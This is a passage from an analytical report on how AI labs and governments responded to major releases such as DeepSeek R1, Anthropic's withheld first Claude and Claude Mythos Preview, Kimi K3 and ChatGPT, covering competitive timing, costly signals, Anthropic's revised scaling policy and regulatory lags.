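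Meta moved staff and attention in response to R1, but the effect on its next models is less clear. Llama 4, released in April, was the first Llama generation to use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. DeepSeek's V3 has the same design and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. But Zuckerberg said in January that Meta had finished the main training of a small Llama 4 model. Meta must have chosen that model's design before it could study R1, though it could have learned from DeepSeek's earlier papers.

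Meta reorganised its AI work in June 2025 under a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, after developers received Llama 4 poorly. R1 may have contributed indirectly by raising the standard developers expected from an open model. The reorganisation did not make Meta more committed to openness, and in July Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it published.

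Google changed the least. It had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. Patel and colleagues found that it was cheaper than R1 and scored higher on the reported tests, though Google had published only three results. Google introduced Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on 5 February 2025 at the same starting price it had charged for Gemini 1.5 Flash since August 2024, so the launch was not a price cut forced by DeepSeek.

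Taboga lists Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron among the open-weights models that American companies released in response to R1. Both companies released new versions after R1, but Google had released the first Gemma models in February 2024, and Nvidia had also released open Nemotron models that year. R1 therefore can't explain why the two companies started releasing open models, though it may have encouraged them to continue.

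### Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese labs

Baidu made the clearest change of policy. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that closed models were better for business. In February 2025 Baidu announced that it would make its chatbot free from April and publish the weights of its next main model, Ernie 4.5, from 30 June. Li told investors that month that DeepSeek had shown how much openness could help a model spread. Given his earlier opposition, Baidu probably would not have planned to publish the weights so soon without R1.

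Alibaba had been publishing the weights of its Qwen models since 2023, so R1 didn't cause its turn to open weights. DeepSeek compared its own small models with an open reasoning model that Alibaba had released in 2024. R1 may have affected when Alibaba launched Qwen2.5-Max, whose weights it kept private. Alibaba launched that model on 29 January 2025, nine days after R1 and on the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, and advertised it as better than DeepSeek's V3. Nine days would not have been enough to train such a model from scratch, but they were enough to decide to launch a finished one during a holiday.

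More Chinese labs published strong models during the rest of the year. Taboga lists Alibaba's Qwen3 in April, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 in July, and MiniMax's M2 in October. Only Moonshot's release looks much like a change of direction, because the company had kept the weights of its previous main model, k1.5, private. Zhipu had been publishing weights since 2022, and MiniMax had released an open model the week before R1.

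Moonshot announced k1.5 on the same day as R1. It was also a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, so at least one other Chinese lab had reached a similar method without seeing DeepSeek's paper. R1's publication probably helped smaller groups more than labs like Moonshot. China's price war began before R1, in May 2024, when DeepSeek's V2 model led Alibaba and Baidu to cut prices sharply.

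### The responses to Kimi K3

As far as outsiders can tell, American labs responded to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 mainly by releasing new models. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Within days, according to Taboga, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place, and Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and efficient model.

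A lab can't train a frontier model in a few days, so K3 could at most have affected when these models were released. Some commentators suspect that American labs hold back finished models until a competitor advances. Taboga finds the sequence consistent with that theory but knows of no public evidence for it. Unlike Altman after R1, neither company is known to have cited K3 as a reason for its launch date. That makes coincidence more plausible, especially since the industry releases so many models.

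K3 also gave rivals less reason than R1 had to change their prices or methods, because Moonshot charged close to frontier prices and open reasoning models were no longer new. On 24 July, Nvidia and a large group of American technology companies, including most of the country's AI labs, publicly defended openness by signing a letter warning of the disadvantages of blanket restrictions on Chinese models.

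### Why cheaper models did not reduce spending

R1's price was one twenty-seventh of o1's. With a price drop that large, total spending falls only if use grows less than 27-fold. Cheap models made it affordable to process whole archives or let software agents work for hours. Reasoning models also add to use because they generate more tokens for each answer.

Taboga estimated how much of OpenRouter's weekly traffic went to four American labs: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

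| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Four labs' closed models | Everything else | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The four labs lost share even though their traffic grew almost fortyfold. Their share barely moved in the year after R1 and then fell sharply over six months, so R1 alone doesn't explain the loss well. Better open models released later probably mattered more. Moonshot's K3 can't account for much of the loss either, because it launched only four days before the last of these weeks.

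OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market, and its customers can switch models easily. Its data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy from a lab under contract. Some of the growth may come from OpenRouter winning customers from other services. A large job from one big customer could also distort the figures for any of the three weeks.

Token share is also a poor measure of spending. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter traffic between May and September 2025 in which closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. If those prices still held in July 2026 and all the other traffic went to open models, the four labs' 13.19 trillion tokens would have cost customers $24.5 million that week, and the other 44.81 trillion $10.3 million. The four labs would have received about 70% of the spending with 23% of the tokens.

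Some customers leave to save money. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, saving several million dollars. But when one company spends less on AI, that can free up money for more AI elsewhere. Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled in the year to April 2026, which is consistent with this.

Labs also use efficiency gains to build better models. A lab with $100 million to spend on training might learn of a method that is four times as efficient. It could then build its planned model for $25 million, or spend the full $100 million on one that would previously have cost $400 million. If the better model will win customers, the lab has good reason to spend the full amount. Patel and colleagues report that Amodei made a similar argument after R1, saying that more capable AI is so valuable that companies quickly reinvest whatever they save.

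Investors had also read too much into R1's low price. To the extent that DeepSeek charged less by accepting a smaller profit, each token still took just as many chips to generate. DeepSeek's chief executive had said in 2024 that his company had enough money but, because of American export controls, not enough advanced chips.

R1's influence is clearest in Baidu's decision to publish its weights and OpenAI's decision to show more reasoning, because both companies' leaders credited DeepSeek. R1 probably also pushed OpenAI towards lower prices and open weights, and it gave smaller groups a training method they could copy. It did not persuade the leading labs to stop scaling up. Altman responded to R1 by saying that OpenAI would mostly continue with its existing research plans, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO calls DeepSeek R1 'impressive'*. Mezha's *OpenAI CEO considers Chinese AI model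 DeepSeek impressive* (2025) reported that he also expected demand for AI to grow and thought companies would need the computing power to meet it.

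## Claude, from a withheld chatbot to Mythos Preview

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, about half a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and decided not to release it. This is the clearest case among the landmark models of a lab giving up a launch because it worried about a race.

Amodei explained the decision on a podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic had feared that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

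Anthropic's published explanation in March 2023 was less dramatic. The company said it had put safety research with Claude ahead of a public launch, and had begun deploying the model once the gap between it and the best public models was smaller. Waiting for that gap to shrink makes sense if Anthropic didn't want to be the first to show the public what such a model could do, and would have been unnecessary if it only wanted time for research. The same document warned that rapid progress could set off "competitive races" and lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems. Anthropic's writing from the time therefore supports Amodei's later account, although he had an obvious interest in presenting the delay as a sacrifice.

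His estimate of a few months is plausible. ChatGPT arrived six to eight months after Anthropic finished training Claude, and Anthropic would have needed some of that time to test the model and build a product around it.

### The rumour that may have hurried ChatGPT

Anthropic kept Claude from the public, but rumours of the chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, according to a June 2026 Reuters article carried by Daily Sabah. Four people familiar with the matter said Altman immediately told staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. One of them recalled having to ship it in two weeks. OpenAI had considered launching its chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4.

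Having four sources strengthens the account, which also fits the launch date. But all four are anonymous and were describing events from three and a half years earlier, and the article quotes no message or memo from November 2022. According to the article, some employees were also already building a "super-assistant", and John Schulman, a co-founder, was reportedly working separately on a chat interface.

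The rumour therefore can't have caused OpenAI to build a chatbot. At most, it brought the launch forward by three and a half months, from 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to 30 November 2022. The real effect may have been smaller, because OpenAI had only considered the March date. The low expectations inside the company don't count against the story, because OpenAI's managers could have wanted to be first even with a product they expected to attract few users.

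To see what this would mean for withholding a model, suppose that Anthropic could have launched Claude on 1 August 2022 and that it would have become as popular as ChatGPT later did.

| Course of events | First popular chatbot | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic launches Claude | 1 August 2022 | None |
| Anthropic waits, and OpenAI hears a rumour | 30 November 2022 | 4 months |
| Anthropic waits, and OpenAI hears nothing | 14 March 2023 | 7½ months |

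On these assumptions, withholding Claude delayed the race by four months, and without the leak the delay would have been nearly twice as long. But in the third case, the public's first popular chatbot would have run on GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT at its launch, so the shock to Google and investors might have been greater.

Labs can't easily prevent such leaks, because researchers change employers and talk to one another, and companies test their products with outside firms. Rumours can also be misleading. If OpenAI heard that Anthropic had a chatbot but not that Anthropic had chosen to hold it back, Altman would have feared a launch that wasn't coming. A lab that wants to reassure its competitors by holding back a product has to tell them it is doing so and give them a reason to believe it.

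### The delay as a costly signal

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how to make such intentions believable. Any company can claim to be careful, so the paper describes four kinds of costly signals, which are statements or actions that will lose the sender money, reputation or political standing if it doesn't follow through.

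| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking a public promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | In the future | Continuing checks on how a lab uses its chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but the sender can recover some of it | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

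The paper treats Claude's delay as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up future revenue that it could not get back. Its main conclusion, quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, is that by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to cause.

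A short calculation shows why the cost matters. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth b to any lab, and a delay costs c in lost revenue. A careful lab also values avoiding a race, by an amount v. A careless lab will delay only if b is greater than c, while a careful lab will delay if b + v is greater than c. The delay distinguishes the two only when

b < c < b + v

Suppose b is $20 million, v is $40 million and c, the cost of delay, is $50 million. The careful lab delays because b + v is $60 million, which is more than c, while the careless lab launches because b alone is less than c. If the delay costs only $10 million, both labs wait, so outsiders learn nothing about either.

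Anthropic's position in 2022 may have been closer to the second case. Nobody yet knew how many people wanted a chatbot, and even OpenAI's staff badly underestimated the number. Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive" in 2026, after seeing what ChatGPT had become. To judge a company by its decision, we need to know the cost it expected at the time, and Anthropic hasn't published an estimate from 2022.

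A simpler objection is that ChatGPT was released anyway. A signal can't influence people who don't receive it, and in 2022 few outsiders knew Claude existed. According to Reuters, the rival that did hear of it sped up. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* concedes that signals can be noisy and that some are unintended.

Anthropic's rule is also hard for a whole industry to adopt. If every lab waited for another to release a comparable product first, nobody would release one. But any lab that didn't wait could start the race, so Anthropic's delay could postpone it only until OpenAI chose to launch.

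The paper did have consequences at OpenAI, because Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, sat on the company's board. Futurism, drawing on a New York Times report, describes an email about a meeting in which Altman reprimanded her. He said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. According to The Decoder, Altman then allegedly tried to have her removed, and other directors concluded he had misrepresented their views to one another. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned four and a half days later, and Toner lost her seat. Altman evidently thought praise for a rival's restraint could damage OpenAI, but there is no sign that Anthropic's delay made OpenAI more cautious about its own releases.

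### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier

Because of the delay, some people came to believe that Anthropic had a general policy of not advancing the frontier. They objected in March 2024, when the company launched Claude 3 and claimed that it outperformed rival models.

Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic, had understood the company to have such a policy. Gwern, the essayist who had taken GPT-3 as evidence for scaling, recalled a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT. Gwern believed Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to raise the standard before catching up. On a podcast in 2022, before ChatGPT, Amodei said Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build models far larger than other companies'. In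 a 2023 interview, he said Anthropic had not caused the acceleration after ChatGPT.

Anthropic's defenders replied that none of this was a promise. Before joining, one employee had understood the strategy to be thinking carefully about when to release models, without a ban on advancing the state of the art. Other staff later said that staying behind was a priority in the early years but never a formal commitment. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied the release of stronger models to stronger safeguards and set no limit based on what other labs had released.

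Some defenders also argued that Claude 3 had hardly moved the frontier. Apart from its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it did little better than the original GPT-4 on common tests and worse than a later version. But Anthropic told someone who asked that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art, and that it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond it.

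A leaked pitch to investors sharpened the dispute. In it, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Critics thought Anthropic must have misled either its investors or the people it had reassured about racing. Gwern disagreed, arguing that a lab could train the best model, keep it private and use it to stay ahead of new entrants while selling a weaker one. Critics doubted that anyone would invest billions in a company that had promised never to sell the best product. Gwern replied that investors had put even more into OpenAI, which had told them to regard the money "in the spirit of a donation".

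Neither side has produced a written promise, so the charge that Anthropic broke a promise is unproven. But Moskovitz and Gwern formed much the same impression of Amodei's intentions, and Anthropic's conduct in 2022 and 2023 fit that impression. The company probably intended to avoid leading public releases, then changed its mind without a clear announcement. In CSET's terms, Anthropic had never tied its hands, since it could drop the policy without any obvious penalty. The policy therefore gave competitors little reason to slow down.

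### Claude Code and OpenAI's turn to business customers

Anthropic mostly followed OpenAI in its first years on the market. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, three people told Reuters. Anthropic began to influence OpenAI in late 2025, when it released a powerful update to Claude Code, a tool that carries out multi-step programming work.

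Programmers were adopting such tools quickly, and businesses were willing to pay for them. Anthropic reports that on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, the share of projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

OpenAI responded by putting more resources into Codex, its own coding product, and into software for companies. By March, according to *No More Side Quests* (Jordamøn, 2026), OpenAI had announced that it would merge ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser into one desktop application, and had shut down Sora, its video generator. Staff had been citing an Axios analysis in which Anthropic took 73% of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time and OpenAI about 27%. The two figures add up to 100%, so the analysis apparently left out Google and every other supplier.

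Anthropic's success was probably an important cause of this reorganisation, but OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The newsletter AI Central notes that those investors would care more about recurring revenue from businesses than about experiments for consumers. OpenAI might have closed Sora for that reason even if Claude Code had been less popular. As with its code red of December 2025, the company was moving effort from one product to another, which does not necessarily make it faster overall.

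Google felt similar pressure. The newsletter Natural20 (2026) describes a "strike force" at Google and a belief among DeepMind staff that Anthropic's coding tools were ahead of Gemini. It cites the head of Claude Code, who said in January that AI was used to write "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, and Alphabet's finance chief, who said in February that agents wrote about half of Google's. These figures may not measure the same thing, and Anthropic's own figure for May was lower, at over 80% of merged code. The test scores Natural20 gives for April show a smaller gap. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 87.6%, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex 85.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.6%, though OpenAI had already said that the test no longer measured coding ability well.

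In February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex almost simultaneously. Neither company could have trained its model in response to the other's launch, but competition could explain the timing if one had a finished model and chose its release date to draw attention away from the other. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-comparison company Arena, told Reuters that people now expect each company to release a model soon after the other does.

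Software shares also fell that month, as investors worried that customers would replace products they paid for with AI. In the study of 31 companies described earlier, the largest falls around 24 February were at firms whose revenue Anthropic's tools directly threatened. Such falls don't slow the labs, because if investors expect spending to move from software vendors to AI companies, they have more reason to finance them.

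### The end of the pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would pause development if it could not make a more dangerous model safe enough. It also said it would judge a model's risks without taking into account the dangerous models that other companies had released, because making allowances for them could start a "race to the bottom".

The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Atlas Daily reported the change under the headline *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. The company's main reason was that a pause by one careful developer would do little good if less careful developers carried on, and might let them set the pace. It also cited a political climate in Washington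 that favoured growth over safety rules.

That reasoning resembles the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The argument has some merit, because a company that stops alone may lose its influence over how others build AI. But every lab can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause. OpenAI had already written a weaker version of the argument into its own framework in 2025.

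Anthropic's business commitments had also made a pause more expensive. Atlas Daily reports that in November 2025, when Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in the company, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. A lab that has promised to buy that much computing needs revenue from new models to pay for it. No known document connects the new policy with a particular rival release, so the policy is better evidence of general competitive pressure. It also makes Claude's early delay a weaker guide to Anthropic's later behavior.

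### Mythos Preview as a public warning

Six weeks after changing the policy, Anthropic again had a model it did not want to release, but this time it said so publicly. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too skilled at hacking to release to the public.

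Anthropic's stated aim for Project Glasswing was to give defenders a head start by letting selected organisations repair their software before less responsible developers had models with the same abilities. The plan assumes that others will catch up. The warning is meant to help defenders use the time before then, and the plan includes no claim that it will stop anyone from building such a model.

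CSET argued in 2023 that developers have to decide how and through which channels to reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal it. Anthropic tried to keep both Claude and the news of it private in 2022, but it publicized Mythos Preview while withholding the model. Outsiders couldn't copy the weights or study the answers of a public chatbot, but every rival learned that a model could find large numbers of serious flaws. That knowledge may be most of what a lab with strong coding models needs to attempt the same.

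Competitors criticized the restriction. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin objected that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" among those who defend computer systems (Mink, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber rejects Mythos playbook*). He had a point, because a small company or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need help more than a technology giant does. But each additional user gives attackers another chance to get in, and the right number of users depends on how well the developer can check who they are.

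### Whether the announcement moved rivals

OpenAI announced its own model for defenders, GPT-5.4-Cyber, on 14 April, a week after Mythos Preview. Reuters' *OpenAI GPT-5.4-Cyber Joins Anthropic Mythos in AI Cybersecurity Space* (2026) describes it as a version of OpenAI's latest flagship model, trained further for defensive work. Willison (2026) called it OpenAI's answer to Mythos.

The dates fit that description, but the rest of the evidence is weaker. Willison also notes that OpenAI had launched Trusted Access for Cyber, the access programme behind the new model, in February. Its users prove their identity with a government document and then face fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had also released Codex Security, an agent that looks for flaws in code and proposes repairs. By mid-April it had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious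 flaws, according to Expert Insights' *OpenAI Fires Back at Anthropic With A New Agent*.

OpenAI explained that it expected to have more capable models within months and wanted defences to improve in step with them. It did not list responding to Anthropic as a reason. Fine-tuning an existing model is much faster than training a new one, so Mythos Preview could have prompted the announcement or brought it forward. But it can't have caused the programme, which was already two months old.

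Despite Matin's criticism, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.4-Cyber at first to vetted security companies, researchers and other organisations. It restricted the successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, even further, giving it to a handpicked group of defenders, according to AI Central. Altman promised to work with the government to decide who should have access. OpenAI may have copied some of Anthropic's restraint, which would be the opposite of a race effect. But OpenAI was already restricting access in its February programme, and both companies had reason to fear being blamed for a serious attack.

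The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, soon found that OpenAI was not far behind. In results published in May, Mythos Preview completed a simulated multi-step attack in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten runs each are too few to show how large the gap is. If both models had about a 50% chance of success on each run, their totals would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

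GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview. Because labs take months to train such models, OpenAI must have developed most of GPT-5.5's hacking ability before Anthropic announced anything. The defence that another lab would soon have demonstrated the same ability is therefore much stronger for Mythos Preview than for GPT-3. Without Anthropic's announcement, the world would probably have learned within weeks that AI could carry out such attacks, so Anthropic can take credit for only a few weeks of extra warning, plus whatever it achieved by presenting the model as a danger and offering it to defenders first.

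### Revenue, listings and a public release

Use of Mythos Preview can explain very little of Anthropic's growth between April and May. The company's run rate passed $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May, adding about $1.4 billion to monthly revenue. Project Glasswing's roughly 50 participants would each have had to pay about $28 million a month to account for that increase, and they began with free credits.

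The publicity may have brought Anthropic customers for its other models. But businesses had been adopting coding agents rapidly since late 2025, which is enough to explain the growth. Finding an effect of Mythos Preview would require weekly sales figures from before and after 7 April, ideally with security work counted separately.

In an April memo to staff that Reuters saw, OpenAI's chief revenue officer called Anthropic's revenue figures inflated. Anthropic counts everything that customers pay, including the part it passes on to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only what is left after it pays Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 and the partner receives $20, Anthropic reports $100 and OpenAI reports $80. Anthropic says it follows established accounting practice. The difference in accounting affects comparisons between the two companies more than it affects estimates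 of Anthropic's growth, unless the partners' share changed a great deal in a month.

Both companies were also hurrying to go public. Advisers had expected OpenAI to move first, but Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June and OpenAI followed a week later. Altman had clashed with his finance chief over whether OpenAI could be ready in time, according to three people. OpenAI had already told investors that it hoped to list as early as September, so Anthropic's filing did not prompt its plan to go public, though it may have determined the week OpenAI filed. There is no evidence that Mythos Preview influenced either filing.

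Anthropic restricted models of this class for nine weeks, until it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to the dates in *The Munition in Every Press Release*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the US government barred foreign nationals from using both models three days after the launch and lifted its restrictions at the end of the month.

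The June launch followed the pattern of March 2023, when Anthropic released Claude after a competitor had nearly caught up. Once GPT-5.5 could complete the same simulated attack, holding back Anthropic's own model protected fewer people and lost the company more sales. Whether the nine weeks were useful depends on how quickly defenders worked. A company that updates its browser automatically could receive repairs in days, while a hospital or power plant with old equipment might need many months.

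## What governments did after each release

Governments reacted to some landmark releases within hours and to others hardly at all. Their responses fall into four kinds. Attention includes hearings, briefings, letters and warnings, which require little from a company beyond its executives' time. In a voluntary process, a government sets up tests or reports that companies can refuse. Binding restraint is a law or order that companies must obey. Support for competing faster includes subsidies, quicker building permits and the removal of rules that slow domestic labs.

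Some measures fit two grades. US export controls on AI chips, for example, bind the companies that sell the chips, but they don't limit what American labs build, and they help those labs keep their lead. The table therefore counts chip controls as support for competing. It gives an early example of each grade and how long after the release it came.

| Release | Attention | Voluntary process | Binding restraint | Support for competing faster |
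|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 28 May 2020 | Little | None | None | French money for BLOOM, released July 2022 (25 months) |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | White House meeting with lab chiefs, 4 May 2023 (5 months) | US commitments, 21 July 2023 (8 months) | Italy's ban, 31 March 2023 (4 months) | British fund of £100 million, 24 April 2023 (5 months) |
| Claude, 14 March 2023 | None separate from ChatGPT's | None separate | None separate | None separate |
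| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | Trump's "wake-up call" remark, 27 January (7 days) | None | Italy's block, 30 January (10 days) | US licence rule for a Nvidia chip, 9 April (79 days) |
| Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | None identified | None identified | None identified | None identified |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | US Treasury meeting with banks (same day) | US order on early access, 2 June (56 days) | US export order on its successors, 12 June (66 days) | European calls for home-grown AI, mid-June (10 weeks) |
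| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | Debate over restricting Chinese models, by 24 July (8 days) | None | None | Tighter US chip controls, 16 November (4 months) |

A government measure in the table may have followed a release without being caused by it. Anthropic announced Claude on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, while governments were still reacting to ChatGPT, so Claude's separate effect is impossible to identify.

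### GPT-3

GPT-3 had little visible effect on public policy. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. On 1 January 2021, the US Congress passed a law to coordinate AI research, but a version had been before the House of Representatives since March 2020, two months before the paper.

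The clearest public responses, French money for BLOOM and Chinese state support for PanGu-alpha, helped people build similar models.

GPT-3 shows that a working model is not always enough to get governments to act. It worked, and researchers at rival labs understood its significance, but most officials had never used it and few voters had heard of it.

### ChatGPT

Italy imposed the first binding restraint, the four-week ban on ChatGPT whose effect on share prices Bertomeu and colleagues measured. The regulator applied existing data-protection law, objecting that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI had also recently leaked some users' data. The regulator was already monitoring chatbots and had acted against another one, Replika, in February 2023, but ChatGPT's popularity probably made it a more urgent target. The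 ban did not slow the training of larger models.

China published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023 and put a softer version into force on 15 August. Services that could influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment, while models not offered to the public were exempt. Chinese regulators had already adopted rules on AI-generated images, sound and text on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China, and Baidu had presented its own chatbot in March 2023. ChatGPT may therefore have influenced the rules mainly by speeding up the arrival of Chinese products that officials wanted to control.

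In the United States, seven companies promised the White House on 21 July 2023 to have their models tested for security risks before release, partly by outside experts. President Biden went further on 30 October with *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government and share its safety test results. That threshold was about 320 times the computation used for GPT-3 and roughly five times an outside estimate for GPT-4, so the requirement was aimed at future models.

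Biden's executive order on AI doesn't name ChatGPT. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to his worries. Reed's account suggests that generative AI as a whole concerned Biden more than any one chatbot.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, but Trump's party had promised the repeal during the campaign. The order had lasted less than 15 months, probably too short for any lab to finish a model above the threshold.

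### How ChatGPT changed the EU's law

Successive drafts of the EU's AI Act are better evidence of ChatGPT's influence than the date of the Act. EU governments agreed their position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT launched. That position already included duties for general-purpose AI, though it left the details for later. The governments had been negotiating these duties for about a year, so ChatGPT can't have given them the idea.

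In June 2023, the European Parliament added separate duties for developers of large models to its draft of the AI Act, citing ChatGPT as an example in its announcement. The final law requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. ChatGPT probably made these rules stronger and more specific, but Europe would have had an AI Act without it.

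Britain responded in April 2023 by setting aside £100 million for a taskforce to promote safe AI and develop the country's own capabilities. By the Bletchley Park summit that November, the taskforce was mainly testing models, and the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. The US government announced its own institute the same week. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the institutes' names, but the institutes continued to test models.

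### Months for governments, weeks for companies

Counting every response from ChatGPT's launch shows how far governments were behind.

| Response | Date | Time since 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's code red | By 21 December 2022 | 3 weeks |
| Microsoft's $10 billion deal | 23 January 2023 | 54 days |
| Italy's ban | 31 March 2023 | 4 months |
| US voluntary commitments | 21 July 2023 | Nearly 8 months |
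| China's measures in force | 15 August 2023 | 8½ months |
| US executive order | 30 October 2023 | 11 months |
| Bletchley summit | 1 November 2023 | 11 months |
| EU AI Act in force | 1 August 2024 | 20 months |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 32 months |
| EU power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 44 months |

Comparing the speed of governments and companies is somewhat unfair, because Microsoft had begun preparing its deal before ChatGPT existed, and a company can declare a code red much more easily than a government can pass a law. Google opened Bard to the public 111 days after ChatGPT's release, and Italy banned ChatGPT ten days after that. Italy's regulator already had suitable powers, and it acted about as quickly as Google did with a finished model.

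New laws took far longer. OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview all came out before the European Commission could fine their developers under the new rules. The 44-month wait for that power slightly overstates the delay, because companies often adjust before regulators can punish them. Most of the leading American labs signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in the summer of 2025, although Meta refused.

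None of these measures stopped the changes rivals had begun making because of ChatGPT. By January 2023, Google had already planned to speed up its safety reviews. Companies that signed the voluntary commitments agreed to test models before launch, but no official had the power to check whether the testing was thorough. Biden's reporting requirement applied only to models larger than any then on sale.

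### DeepSeek R1 and the urge to compete

On 21 January 2025, one day after R1's release, Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. Stargate was not a response to R1, since a plan of that size takes more than a day to arrange.

On 27 January, the day Nvidia's shares fell, Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. Three days later Italy's regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and on 4 February Australia banned the company's products from government devices. Several other governments and American states imposed similar bans. These restrictions concerned data sent to China and couldn't remove the open weights from circulation.

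Both sides of the debate over chip export controls could use R1 as evidence. Opponents could argue that DeepSeek had built a strong model despite the controls, while supporters could quote its chief executive's complaint about the shortage of advanced chips. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It relaxed this policy in July. The US had restricted AI chip exports since October 2022, so R1 at most affected the timing and details of the April rule.

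The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is also weak evidence of a response to R1. Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, with a deadline of 180 days, and his advisers delivered it almost exactly on time. It contained more than 90 measures, and at its launch he promised "to do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", according to CIO Dive. R1 made talk of an AI race more persuasive, but an administration that wanted fewer rules and more data centres would probably have written much the same plan without it.

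### Mythos Preview and the banks

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of major banks on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They called the meeting at short notice to make sure the banks were protecting themselves, according to people familiar with it cited in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), which first reported the meeting. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (2026) counts five chief executives at the meeting.

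Bessent and Powell can hardly have organised this in the hours after a public announcement. Anthropic had already been discussing the model with US officials, so the two men probably acted on private information. That weakens the claim that only a public demonstration can alert a government.

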